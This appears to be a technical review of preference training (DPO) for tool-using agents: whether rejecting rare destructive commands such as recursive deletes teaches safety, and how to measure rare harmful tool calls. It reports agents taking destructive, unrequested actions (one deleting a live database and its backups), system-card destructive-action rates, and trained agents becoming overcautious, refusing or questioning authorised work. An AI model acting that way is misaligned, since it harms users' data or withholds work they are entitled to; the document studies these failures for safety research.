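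Both accounts can be right about these pairs. In the version with two paths, the two responses have very similar gradients, so the chosen response can lose probability even if the rejected path is only moderately rare. In the version with a question, the rejected response has a much larger gradient, but the question should not lose probability as long as the two gradients point in sufficiently different directions.

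Shared formatting after the path probably matters less than it did in the sentiment experiment. Suppose a closing quotation mark has a probability of 0.99 after the cache path and 0.98 after the data path, with only one alternative token. In Yuan and colleagues' simplified model, a step of size 1 would lower the chosen response's log-probability at that token by only about 0.0002 nats. If the chosen path's distinguishing token started at 0.95 and the rejected path's near zero, the same step would add about 0.05 nats there. Cancelling that gain would take about 250 such formatting tokens. A shared explanation written after the command could lower the chosen response's probability more, because the model is less certain of its wording.

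A long rejected response can reverse the score for the version with a question. Suppose, for illustration, that the average inner product is 1 among the question's embeddings and 0.6 between the question's embeddings and the command's.

| Length of the question (tokens) | Length of the rejected command (tokens) | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | −160 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 40 | +80 | −0.4 |
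| 20 | 200 | +2,000 | −0.4 |

The ordinary score rates a short question paired with a long destructive script as being at high risk of displacement, even though their meanings are very different. Under the normalized score, the risk does not depend on length. The gradients suggest that the effect of length depends on how predictable the extra tokens are. Tokens to which the model assigns low probability make the rejected response's gradient larger and displacement easier, while predictable formatting adds almost nothing. A developer could reduce the risk by cutting the script down to the destructive command, or by having the chosen response list the large files before it asks its question.

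The pair with two paths trains the agent's choice of path but does not directly discourage starting a recursive delete, because the gradients from the shared opening tokens cancel. The pair with a question discourages the deletion, starting at the first token where the responses differ.

### Which tool calls could gain

Razin and colleagues show that, for one-token responses, the alternatives that gain probability are the tokens whose unembeddings point most strongly in the direction of $W_w - W_l$. In the version with two paths, these could be the names of other cache folders, or the name of an unrelated directory if its vector happens to point the same way. Deleting that directory might be as harmful as deleting the data. In the version with a question, the two responses probably first differ where one has ordinary text and the other has the marker that opens a tool call. Other questions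 might gain probability, but so might a reply that claims the task is finished.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers some support for the more reassuring possibility, that the lost probability goes to responses similar to the chosen one. After one update on a single pair, responses similar in meaning to the chosen one became more likely, while an unrelated response hardly changed. If tool-using agents behave the same way, training on one clarifying question would also make similar questions more likely. But the chosen response also gained probability in that experiment, so the result does not show where probability goes when the chosen response loses it.

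Other pairs in the dataset can also lower the chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues prove, again for one-token responses, that a chosen response tends to lose log-probability if it appears as the rejected response to another prompt that the model represents similarly. A dataset for agents could easily contain such a conflict, for example if a recursive delete is chosen for "remove the old build folder" but rejected for a vague request for disk space. If the model represents the two requests similarly, training on the second would make the agent less likely to carry out the first and more likely to ask about a deletion the user has already requested.

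For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how any alternative's log-probability changes, but its coefficients can be positive or negative. They could not determine the typical signs, so they leave open which responses gain probability in general. In their refusal experiment, they could sort every output as either a refusal or a harmful answer. Tool calls are harder to sort by similarity, because a safe deletion and a disastrous one can differ by a single character in the path.

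A developer can check part of this directly by writing out plausible alternatives and comparing their log-probabilities before and after training. These might include other clarifying questions, moving files to the trash, and deletions with different paths. The comparison would reveal a harmful call whose log-probability had risen from −60 nats to −20, which sampling would almost certainly miss, but only if the developer had included that call.

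## What a model can learn from a mistake it would not make

The argument for using a recursive delete as the rejected response is that the model may generalize from it. Training that lowers the probability of one string also lowers the probability of similar strings, as Ren and Sutherland saw with rephrasings of rejected responses. Enough such pairs might teach the model a broader rule, such as checking what a path contains before deleting it. It would then also make fewer of its more likely mistakes, such as running a cleanup command with one wrong character in the path.

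A model can become less likely to produce a family of similar strings without learning the rule they break. For example, it could learn to avoid the tokens of a recursive delete and still clean up just as carelessly with other commands. Most of the evidence on what rejected responses teach comes from chat, mathematics and medical questions.

### Changing one side of the pair

To find out which side of a pair matters more, Pan and colleagues applied DPO to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after ordinary fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. In one series of datasets, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, while in the other they always used the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The table gives the trained models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in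 which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline's. Before DPO, the win rate was 12.7%.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 prompts | Win rate, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
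| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

In these runs, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 1.7 points on Open Assistant 2 and 2.9 on UltraFeedback, while changing the chosen response moved it by 5.7 and 10.7. Still, the worst rejected response gave the highest win rate on both datasets, and on UltraFeedback it also gave the highest score on three of the four other benchmarks.

In a further experiment by Pan and colleagues, DPO gained more from better chosen responses than from a larger difference in quality between the chosen and rejected ones. Datasets with a large gap beat datasets with a small one by 3.0 to 4.6 points, which fits many developers' belief that a larger gap helps, but their chosen responses were also better. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones, the advantage of a large gap shrank to between 0.8 and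 1.4 points. Better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Two datasets with very different bad responses can lead to much the same policy. One theorem suggests why, because in it the optimum depends on how often a response is chosen relative to how often it is rejected. If a response is almost never chosen, that ratio is close to zero across a wide range of rejection frequencies.

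In one version of DPO, the chosen responses stay fixed and the policy generates the rejected ones as it trains. Averaged over a policy's own samples, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, because probabilities sum to one. When beta is small, the updates from the rejected responses therefore nearly cancel, leaving ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drift. Experimental results were consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 37.6% for this version of DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning, and on Open Assistant 2 the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. The updates don't cancel for a hand-written delete command, because the policy didn't sample it, so they do change the model, though not necessarily in a useful direction.

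Where the responses come from may matter more than how bad the rejected ones are. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the UltraFeedback data on-policy, without changing the average quality of the chosen responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. No change in the quality of the rejected responses had as large an effect.

### The worst of 200 samples

A developer who samples many responses to a prompt usually uses the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this becomes a poor choice as the number of samples grows. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and picked seven: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

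With the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 43.1% on AlpacaEval 2 when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one, and 48.1% when it scored two standard deviations below the mean. In a repeat with 400 samples per prompt, the win rate was similar across a broad range of rejected responses, at 49.1% for two standard deviations below the mean, 48.3% for one below, and 48.2% for the mean itself. It fell to 42.0% at the minimum and to 28.4% at two standard deviations above the mean, where the chosen and rejected responses were almost equally good.

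This fits the results of Pan and colleagues better than it first seems. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random samples, regardless of how many candidates there are for the chosen response. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the good region.

Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses had the lowest training loss of the six kinds compared, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They argue that the reward difference between the two extremes is so large that the loss saturates. But they confuse the reward model's score with DPO's implicit reward, which starts at zero for every response. Their other suggestion, that the extremes are outliers, is more convincing. The lowest of 200 normally distributed scores would lie only about 2.7 standard deviations below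 the mean, and moving there from two standard deviations below is unlikely to cause a 5-point drop by itself. The lowest-scoring response could cause such a drop if it is often something odd, such as garbled text, that has little in common with the model's usual faults.

All these rejected responses were on-policy, so the model wrote even the strangest one once in a few hundred attempts. The experiment also varied the score of the rejected response, not its probability. It therefore doesn't show what a model would learn from rejecting a delete command with a probability of $10^{-26}$, but it gives no reason to expect that a model would learn more from a more extreme mistake.

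### Random errors and near misses

In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) trained three models to answer medical exam questions in their own words. For DPO, the chosen response was the correct answer and the rejected response was one of the question's three wrong options, picked at random. The table gives the share of 500 test questions that each model answered with an exact match.

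| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |

DPO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the two stronger models and better on the weakest. Tanna and Jindal conclude that the value of a random wrong answer depends on how uncertain the model is. A model that already gives a wrong drug a low probability learns little from being trained to reject it.

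This idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Each DPO result comes from a single run, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Even on Llama, DPO scored slightly lower than fine-tuning on a second measure, word overlap with the correct answer (0.113 against 0.124). The training loss of the two stronger models dropped sharply to almost zero near step 400 and then recovered, so unstable training could also explain their poor results. Most importantly, the study compares DPO with fine-tuning and does not compare random wrong answers with well-chosen ones. The wrong options in a medical exam are also written to be plausible, which makes them much harder to reject than a recursive delete.

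*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of rejected response in mathematics. Its method, PACE, has the model try each problem twice. If both attempts fail, PACE gives the model one of its failed solutions and the correct answer, and the model looks for the point where the solution went wrong and writes a corrected version. The corrected solution becomes the chosen response and the failed one the rejected response. A filter removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the pair only if the model can recover that answer from the remaining steps.

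The argument for such near misses is that the chosen and rejected solutions differ mainly at the error. The gradients from any shared opening cancel, so training concentrates on a step the model actually gets wrong. A random rejected response differs from the chosen one in dozens of ways, most of them unrelated to the model's errors.

On five mathematics benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 17.9% before training and 22.2% after training with PACE, which uses the model's own near misses as rejected responses. With random rejected responses instead, it averaged 19.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected solutions alone lowered the average to 11.0%. Training with near misses therefore scored 2.4 points higher than training with random responses, which scored 8.8 points higher than fine-tuning without rejected responses. The 8.8-point gap may simply reflect damage that DPO prevented, rather than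 anything the model learned from the random responses. DPO keeps the model closer to its starting point than fine-tuning does, because each pair has less effect on training as its margin grows.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) contains contrary evidence. It divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference between the two responses' ratings and ran ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with large differences gave a lower training loss, higher reward accuracy and better alignment. An easier task would explain the first two results, but the better alignment is a real objection to training on near misses. It may have occurred because the chosen responses in pairs with large differences tend to be of higher quality, as they were in the datasets of Pan and colleagues.

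Two responses can differ greatly in quality even when their wording is similar. In PACE's pairs, a failed solution and its correction have an average text similarity of about 0.95, but only one is right. A cleanup command with the correct path and the same command with one wrong character would form a similar pair. If the result from mathematics carries over, an agent would learn more from that pair than from a recursive delete it would never run. The risk is displacement, which Razin and colleagues trace to pairs whose responses the model represents similarly.

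### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence for the hopeful view. It examines whether a model can improve by training on pairs in which both responses are worse than what it already writes. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses.

The simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 sections per response. After DPO on pairs that preferred 3 sections to 2, it wrote 81.1, with nearly every word a new heading. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 3-section responses instead lowered the original average to 4.4. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with 3 sections on both sides left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned from the original pairs to write more sections,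 and it wrote far more than either response in a pair contained.

Geng and colleagues then tested this on general ability. They started from Tülu 3, an open training recipe whose preference data consists of responses from much larger models, judged by GPT-4o. They kept its prompts and its starting model, which has 8 billion parameters, but always preferred a response from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to one from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. The larger Qwen model, which wrote the chosen responses, scores only 57.5.

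These results show that a rejected response can contribute a great deal. In Cai and colleagues' coding work, rejected responses from a much smaller model worked better than those from a model of equal size, which is consistent with this. But across 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models, performance rose with the average difference in quality only until that difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off.

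Geng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues started from the same model but disagree about the chosen response. Geng and colleagues found that improving it helped little once it was as good as the output of the model being trained, while Pan and colleagues found that further improvements kept helping. The disagreement may come partly from the tests, since the largest gains Pan and colleagues report are on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues average. They largely agree about the rejected response. Once it is clearly worse than the chosen one, making it even worse adds little, and a command that wipes a data directory is already far worse than the chosen response.

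### Room to improve and room to overshoot

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. A student model learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher to those of a worse one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines between the ideal classifier and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

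where $N$ measures how far the teachers' errors line up with the student's own. The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. For a student that is right 80% of the time, $1-\alpha_0^2$ is about 0.35, and for one that is right 99% of the time it is about 0.001. The second term can shrink more slowly, in proportion to the square root of $1-\alpha_0^2$, so a nearly perfect student is in more danger of learning the teachers' errors.

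Applying this result to agents is an inference, since the proof concerns neither language models nor tool calls. The agent already almost never runs a recursive delete after a vague request, so the theory predicts almost no gain on that specific choice. But the open-weight agents that Plaut tested had plenty of room to improve at deciding whether to gather information before acting. A pair with the delete command as the rejected response could help if the model learned from it to gather information first more often.

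The developer does not choose which difference between the two responses the model learns. In the disk-space pair, the chosen response asks instead of acting, but it also lists files, uses safer tools and never touches the data directory. The safety tests by Geng and colleagues show that a model can learn a difference nobody intended. Training on the two Qwen models' responses left refusals of plainly unsafe requests almost unchanged, but resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The researchers suspect that the pairs taught the model to resist jailbreaks less, because the larger Qwen model, which wrote the chosen responses, is itself easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably explain part of the drop.

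The model could also learn the intended difference too strongly. A preference for 3 headings over 2 does not set a limit of 10, just as a preference for asking over deleting does not specify when an agent should stop asking. The analogy suggests that an agent trained on thousands of such pairs might ask permission to list files, or refuse to remove an old build folder that the user has named. Early saturation would weaken this effect along with the useful one. Including pairs in which the agent rightly carries out an authorised deletion would help it learn when to stop asking.

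### When the rejected response has its effect

The experiments so far compare finished models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, developed a way to see what the chosen and rejected responses each contribute during training. They call it endpoint probing. They first train a model to the end and record its responses to new prompts, which are the endpoints. Then they go back to earlier checkpoints and calculate

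$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the endpoints and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. If $\delta$ is positive, a small training step at that checkpoint makes the final responses more likely. Gradients add, so the researchers can split $\mathcal{L}$ into the push on chosen responses and the push on rejected ones and calculate $\delta$ for each. The score closely matched the actual effect of single training steps.

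When Pythia-2.8B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and probed with new prompts from the same dataset, the chosen responses moved it towards its final answers, and the rejected responses had no clear shaping effect. With prompts from another dataset, Anthropic-HH, the chosen responses moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the rejected ones pushed against them. Later in training, these effects reversed. In Qwen3-1.7B, too, the rejected responses had a sustained shaping effect only in the later phase.

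This supports the hope in one respect, because the rejected responses affected what the model wrote for prompts unlike those in training. But the endpoints are whatever the final model writes, so a positive score does not mean the answers improved. The prompts also came from a related task, helpful conversation. The change of roles is a reason to doubt Ren's assumption that the squeezing caused by single updates adds up over a whole run.

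If a catastrophic pair like the disk-space one saturates early, it contributes little gradient in the later phase, when rejected responses shape answers to unfamiliar prompts. In a mixed dataset, most of that influence would come from the ordinary pairs, whose margins grow more slowly.

That conclusion is an inference and could be wrong in two ways. First, the later phase may depend on the state of the model instead of the number of steps, in which case training on easy pairs would reach it sooner. Second, the early push may be useful, since win rates fell when Wang and colleagues removed the rejected responses' contribution from the early phase. They think this contribution restrains the chosen responses. A catastrophic command might provide the same restraint, but so might any other rejected response, and an ordinary mistake would provide it for longer.

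A developer could test this directly with endpoint probing, which can score the catastrophic pairs in a mixed dataset separately because gradients add across pairs. The developer would need new prompts that set tasks where an agent is liable to do damage, and would also have to check whether the final responses to them were any safer.

### When an easy rejected response could still be informative

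A command that one model would almost never run may be more likely from another. A small model, or one with little training on tools, might give the recursive delete a log-probability of −8 instead of −60 and run it about once in 3,000 attempts. Training against the command would then correct a mistake the model sometimes makes, much as random wrong answers may have helped the weakest of the medical models. Developers who reuse a preference dataset can check for this by measuring the log-probabilities of its rejected responses under each new model.

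The pair could still help a model that would almost never run the command if the command shares a cause with more likely mistakes. Suppose an agent tends to assume that a path is safe without looking at what it contains. This tendency could cause both the faulty cleanup and, very rarely, the recursive delete, and training against the delete might weaken it. If the wrong character in the cleanup command is only a copying slip, the two mistakes don't share a cause. To tell these cases apart, a developer could train on recursive deletes alone and then measure how much log-probability the faulty and correct cleanup commands each lose. If the faulty command loses much more, the agent has learned something about paths. If both lose the same amount, it has only become less willing to delete.

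The action may also be much more likely in another context. A recursive delete with a log-probability of −60 nats after a vague request could be at −5 when the disk is full, several milder cleanups have failed and the user is impatient. A pair written for that situation is not far off-policy, and lowering the command's probability there would prevent real accidents. A developer who has only the pair with the vague request must rely on the effect carrying over to the full-disk context. The later phase that Wang and colleagues observed makes this possible, but their two sets of prompts were probably much more alike than these two contexts are.

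## Experiments with tool-using agents and the measurement of rare actions

DPO has made tool-using agents safer in published experiments, but the rejected responses were mistakes the agents often made. The experiments don't show what happens when the agent would almost never make the rejected tool call, and ordinary safety tests are too small to measure the effect.

### Rejecting what agents already do

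Plaut trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B, all open-weight models, on ToolEmu. Both responses in each preference pair were complete trajectories for the same task, and the chosen one had the higher safety score. Each model trained on 72 of the 144 tasks and then attempted the other 72. One evaluator model scored the training trajectories and a different one scored the test runs, so an agent could not do well just by learning the training evaluator's quirks.

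The table averages the scores, which run from 0 to 3, over the four models and both evaluators.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Safety pairs, beta 0.1 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety pairs, beta 0.05 | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Pairs ranked by the average of safety and helpfulness, beta 0.1 | 1.97 | 1.71 |
| Pairs ranked by the average of safety and helpfulness, beta 0.05 | 2.13 | 1.67 |

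One test task asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a drug without saying how much larger. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose of 1,500 mg and changed the order. After training on safety pairs, it asked the user to confirm the new dose.

Before training, all four models often acted without checking. NeMo's results are the most useful because all its training pairs were off-policy. Its safety score rose by 1.01 points at a beta of 0.05, compared with an average of 1.06 for the other three models. NeMo therefore learned from off-policy text, but that text described a kind of mistake it already made. A recursive delete with a log-probability of −60 nats is different because its wording is off-policy and the behaviour itself is also rare.

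Gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. Across all the training configurations, changes in the two scores lay close to a downward-sloping line, with an $R^2$ of 0.77. Even training on pairs ranked by the average of the two scores made the models less helpful. The training data included trajectories from models such as GPT-5.1 that were both safe and helpful, typically because the agent gathered information before acting, but the trained models did not learn to do this consistently. Plaut suggests that the combined datasets may have been too small, at 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 11,000 in each safety dataset. Another likely reason is that stopping is easier to learn than investigating, since a complete refusal usually receives the maximum safety score.

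Plaut's main result is that 84% of the safety gain remained after a second round of DPO on helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness pairs may have been weak, which he does not rule out. Training on them alone at a beta of 0.05 left average helpfulness almost unchanged at 2.21, so they were not a demanding test of whether safety training lasts.

### Pairs that differ at one decision

Two complete trajectories can differ at dozens of steps, most of them unrelated to safety. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) build pairs that differ at a single step. Their agent is a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model that controls a simulated household robot, one action at a time. When a run breaks a safety rule, they return the simulator to the step responsible, have GPT-4o explain the problem, and let the agent choose again. They then remove the explanation from the prompt, so that the agent's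 original unsafe action and its safer second choice share the same context. In one pair, the robot is holding a wet paper towel in front of a running fan. The rejected action wipes the fan, and the chosen action switches it off first.

The loss is ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a safety rule, out of 32 held-out tasks from IS-Bench, a benchmark of household chores.

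| Training | Safe success | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 1 |
| DPO on complete trajectories | 0.000 | 0 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 0.219 | 7 |
| DPO on branch pairs, without imitation | 0.250 | 8 |
| Imitation, then DPO on branch pairs | 0.281 | 9 |

Imitation alone solved seven tasks, so it could account for most of the full method's success. But branch pairs also worked without imitation, raising the agent's safe successes from one to eight. With the same loss, pairs of complete trajectories reduced them to zero, and requiring both trajectories in a pair to complete the task did not help. These results support putting both actions in the same context.

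The result on the 32 held-out tasks is weaker evidence that DPO adds much to imitation, because the full method solved only two more tasks than imitation alone. Each score also comes from a single training run, and Lee and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using the same 32 tasks. Twenty steps after its best checkpoint, the full method's score had fallen from 0.281 to 0.161. Two larger sets of modified tasks give better evidence. On 147 tasks with an extra object in the scene, the rate of safe success was nearly the same for imitation (0.347) and the full method (0.355), but the full method met 59% of the safety conditions and imitation only 39%. Many of these scenes probably resemble training tasks, since only 32 tasks were held out.

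Training on complete trajectories failed here but worked for Plaut, perhaps because a ToolEmu agent can raise its safety score by stopping to ask a question, whereas safe success on IS-Bench requires finishing the chore. Plaut also had far more pairs than Lee and colleagues, who trained on 475 branch pairs and gave the other methods datasets of the same size.

The results in *SafeBranch* support the form of the disk-space pair, in which a question and a delete command follow the same context, because branch pairs have the same form. They do not support choosing a catastrophic action as the rejected response, because every rejected action in *SafeBranch* came from the agent's own runs.

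Two further results show how well training in one context carries over to another. When Lee and colleagues left GPT-4o's explanation in the training prompts and tested without it, the full method's safe success fell from 0.281 to 0.138, so the agent's safe behavior had depended partly on that hint. In a second simulator, accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.428 on hazards that could damage property, but only from 0.000 to 0.078 on falls and trips, a category that had produced no training pairs.

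### Scripted mistakes from a trained model

Unlike *SafeBranch*, *SaFeR-ToolKit* can supply mistakes that the agent does not make. Its scripted seed errors include missing tools, unsuitable tools, tools used for something other than their stated purpose, invented findings, and broken logic between steps. The researchers fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on these seeds to write the rejected side of each pair. This perturbation model receives only an image and a question.

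After imitation training, DPO on these pairs raised the share of answers with the top safety score from 65.9% to 70.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 73.2% to 77.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Helpfulness also rose, unlike in Plaut's results. But the "tools" are written reasoning steps and cannot delete anything. The scripted seed errors were used only to train the perturbation model, so the results do not show whether DPO on that model's traces works better than DPO on the seed errors would have.

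The researchers argue that the sampled traces are close to what the target model would write. This is plausible for the smaller target, which started from the same model as the perturbation model, and for mistakes such as skipping a check. The argument would not hold for a recursive delete. A perturbation model trained on such commands would write them, but the target model would give their rare tokens almost no probability. Sampling would make the surrounding text more natural without making the mistake more likely under the target model.

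### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a direct test of DPO on destructive tool calls with near-zero probability, although a limited search could have missed one. In the closest work from a laboratory, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5.3-Codex to leave users' edits alone in situations that provoked it to interfere with them.

A direct test would keep the agent, the prompts and the chosen responses fixed and change only the rejected response:

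| Group | Rejected response | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recursive delete at about −60 nats | Effect of a far off-policy catastrophe |
| B | Faulty cleanup command that the agent sometimes runs | Effect of a real mistake |
| C | Random letters, about as improbable as the delete | Effect of an improbable string with no useful meaning |
| D | None, with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response | Effect of the chosen response alone |

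After training, every group would attempt new tasks, including some in which the original agent sometimes destroys data and others in which the user has authorised a deletion that the agent should carry out. If group A made fewer destructive mistakes than group C without refusing more authorised deletions, the agent would have learned something from the meaning of the delete command. If the two groups did equally well, the command would have mattered only as an improbable string. Group B's results would show whether the agent learns more from an ordinary mistake.

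The pairs would saturate at different speeds, so the groups could differ just because some learned more from the chosen response. Researchers could check this by also comparing checkpoints where the chosen response had gained the same log-probability. Several training runs per group would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

If the original agent made a destructive mistake in 2.9% of runs, the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, this experiment would need only about 1,600 independent runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. It can only measure mistakes that are common enough to count, which are also the ones a developer most needs to prevent.

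### One command or every harmful command

It is much harder to find out whether the catastrophic calls themselves have become rarer. The log-probability of the exact delete command is easy to compute, but other commands, such as a short script, would destroy the same directory.

Suppose such a script has a log-probability of −25 nats in the same context. The agent's total probability of destroying the directory is then at least $e^{-25}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$, and the delete command contributes only about $10^{-26}$ of that. If DPO lowers the command from −60 nats to −110, the total barely changes. If training also raises the script from −25 nats to −20, the total grows about 150-fold even though the pair's margin looks excellent.

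Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how often models give instructions for making dangerous substances. They used three measurements. The probability of one specific sentence takes little computation but misses every rewording. The probability of a revealing keyword, given the text before it, takes equally little computation and is usually higher, but it assumes that the model has already written that text. Sampling many answers and checking each for the keyword comes closest to measuring how often models give such instructions, but it takes the most computation.

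A developer could measure the probability that an agent starts any deletion when it chooses a command. This would cover many paths and flags at once, but it would also count legitimate deletions and miss scripts that delete files later.

### Why ordinary tests see nothing

Suppose the combined rate of all kinds of harmful calls is $10^{-8}$ per call. An agent that makes a billion calls will make about ten harmful ones, but a test of 1,000 calls has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing any.

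If $n$ independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A type of failure that never appeared in that simulation could still happen about once in every 18,000 tasks. To show that a rate is below $10^{-8}$, a developer would need about 300 million runs without a failure. Detecting that DPO had halved such a rate would take several billion runs of each version of the model.

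The overall rate is also an average over contexts, and a few contexts can dominate it. Suppose a recursive delete has a log-probability of −60 nats in almost every context but −5 in one context out of a million. The average rate is then about $7 \times 10^{-9}$, and nearly all of it comes from that one context, so training that makes the command less likely only in the other contexts would prevent almost no accidents.

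### Estimating and forecasting rare behaviour

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that plain sampling fails when a behaviour's probability is far below $1/n$, because $n$ samples nearly always give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. The paper studies how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely output. The model always writes its most likely token, so the randomness comes from the input.

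*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. One method it studies breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. The method scores samples by how close they come to the event, discards those below a threshold, makes new samples from the survivors and raises the threshold. If one sample in ten survives each of eight rounds, the estimate is $0.1^8$, or $10^{-8}$. With 1,000 samples per round, that takes 8,000 samples instead of hundreds of millions.

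Those two papers concern single tokens, but a tool call has dozens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole completion as one path through a random process, which is closer to what agent developers need.

Importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce costs, also works on whole responses. The developer samples from a second distribution $q$ that produces harmful calls often, such as the same agent with an added instruction to wipe the disk, and corrects for the difference:

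$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is harmful}]\;\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The fraction reduces the weight of each harmful response according to how much less likely the agent is to write it without the instruction. The same samples can be used to evaluate the model before and after DPO, because only $\pi_\theta$ changes. However, the estimate can be far too low. For example, an agent told to wipe the disk will write deliberate deletions and may never write a cleanup command with one wrong character, even if that is the harmful call it is most likely to make without the instruction.

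Jones and colleagues forecast how probable a harmful behaviour will be when a model is used in many more contexts than a developer can test. Let $p$ be the probability that a given context produces the behaviour. They compute $-\log(-\log p)$ for each test context, take the ten highest values and fit a straight line to their rise with the logarithm of the number of contexts. They then extend the line to forecast the value for the most dangerous context in a larger set.

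Suppose a class of harmful calls has a log-probability of −40 nats in the worst of 100 contexts and −30 nats in the worst of 1,000. If each tenfold increase in contexts multiplies the worst-case log-probability by the same factor of 0.75, the forecast for the worst of a million contexts is about −12.7 nats, or 3 chances in a million. A test on 1,000 contexts would almost certainly produce no harmful call, but the log-probabilities measured in it could still be used to forecast the risk at larger scale.

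When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested forecasts for query sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set. The method assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of queries as the test set, and a fit to ten values can change considerably from one test set to another. Their experiments on harmful actions used multiple-choice questions instead of tool calls. Still, forecasts made before and after DPO could show whether training had helped in the most dangerous contexts or only in the safe ones.

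### Contexts that make the action tempting

Developers can also build the dangerous contexts themselves, using real accidents as a guide. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* describes an agent that deleted a live database and its backups with a command the user had never requested. When the user asked why, the agent said it had guessed instead of checking whether the storage volume's identifier applied across environments. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but developers could easily recreate the ambiguous identifier in a test.

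Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) includes two tests of destructive actions. The first uses a simulated production system, and *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page of online notes on the card, lists failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In the second, a model continues a coding session that contained a destructive action, starting from a point before that action. According to *Claude Code*, another page of the same notes, Opus 4.6 acted destructively in about 40% to 48% of these continuations and Mythos Preview in about 15% to 25%.

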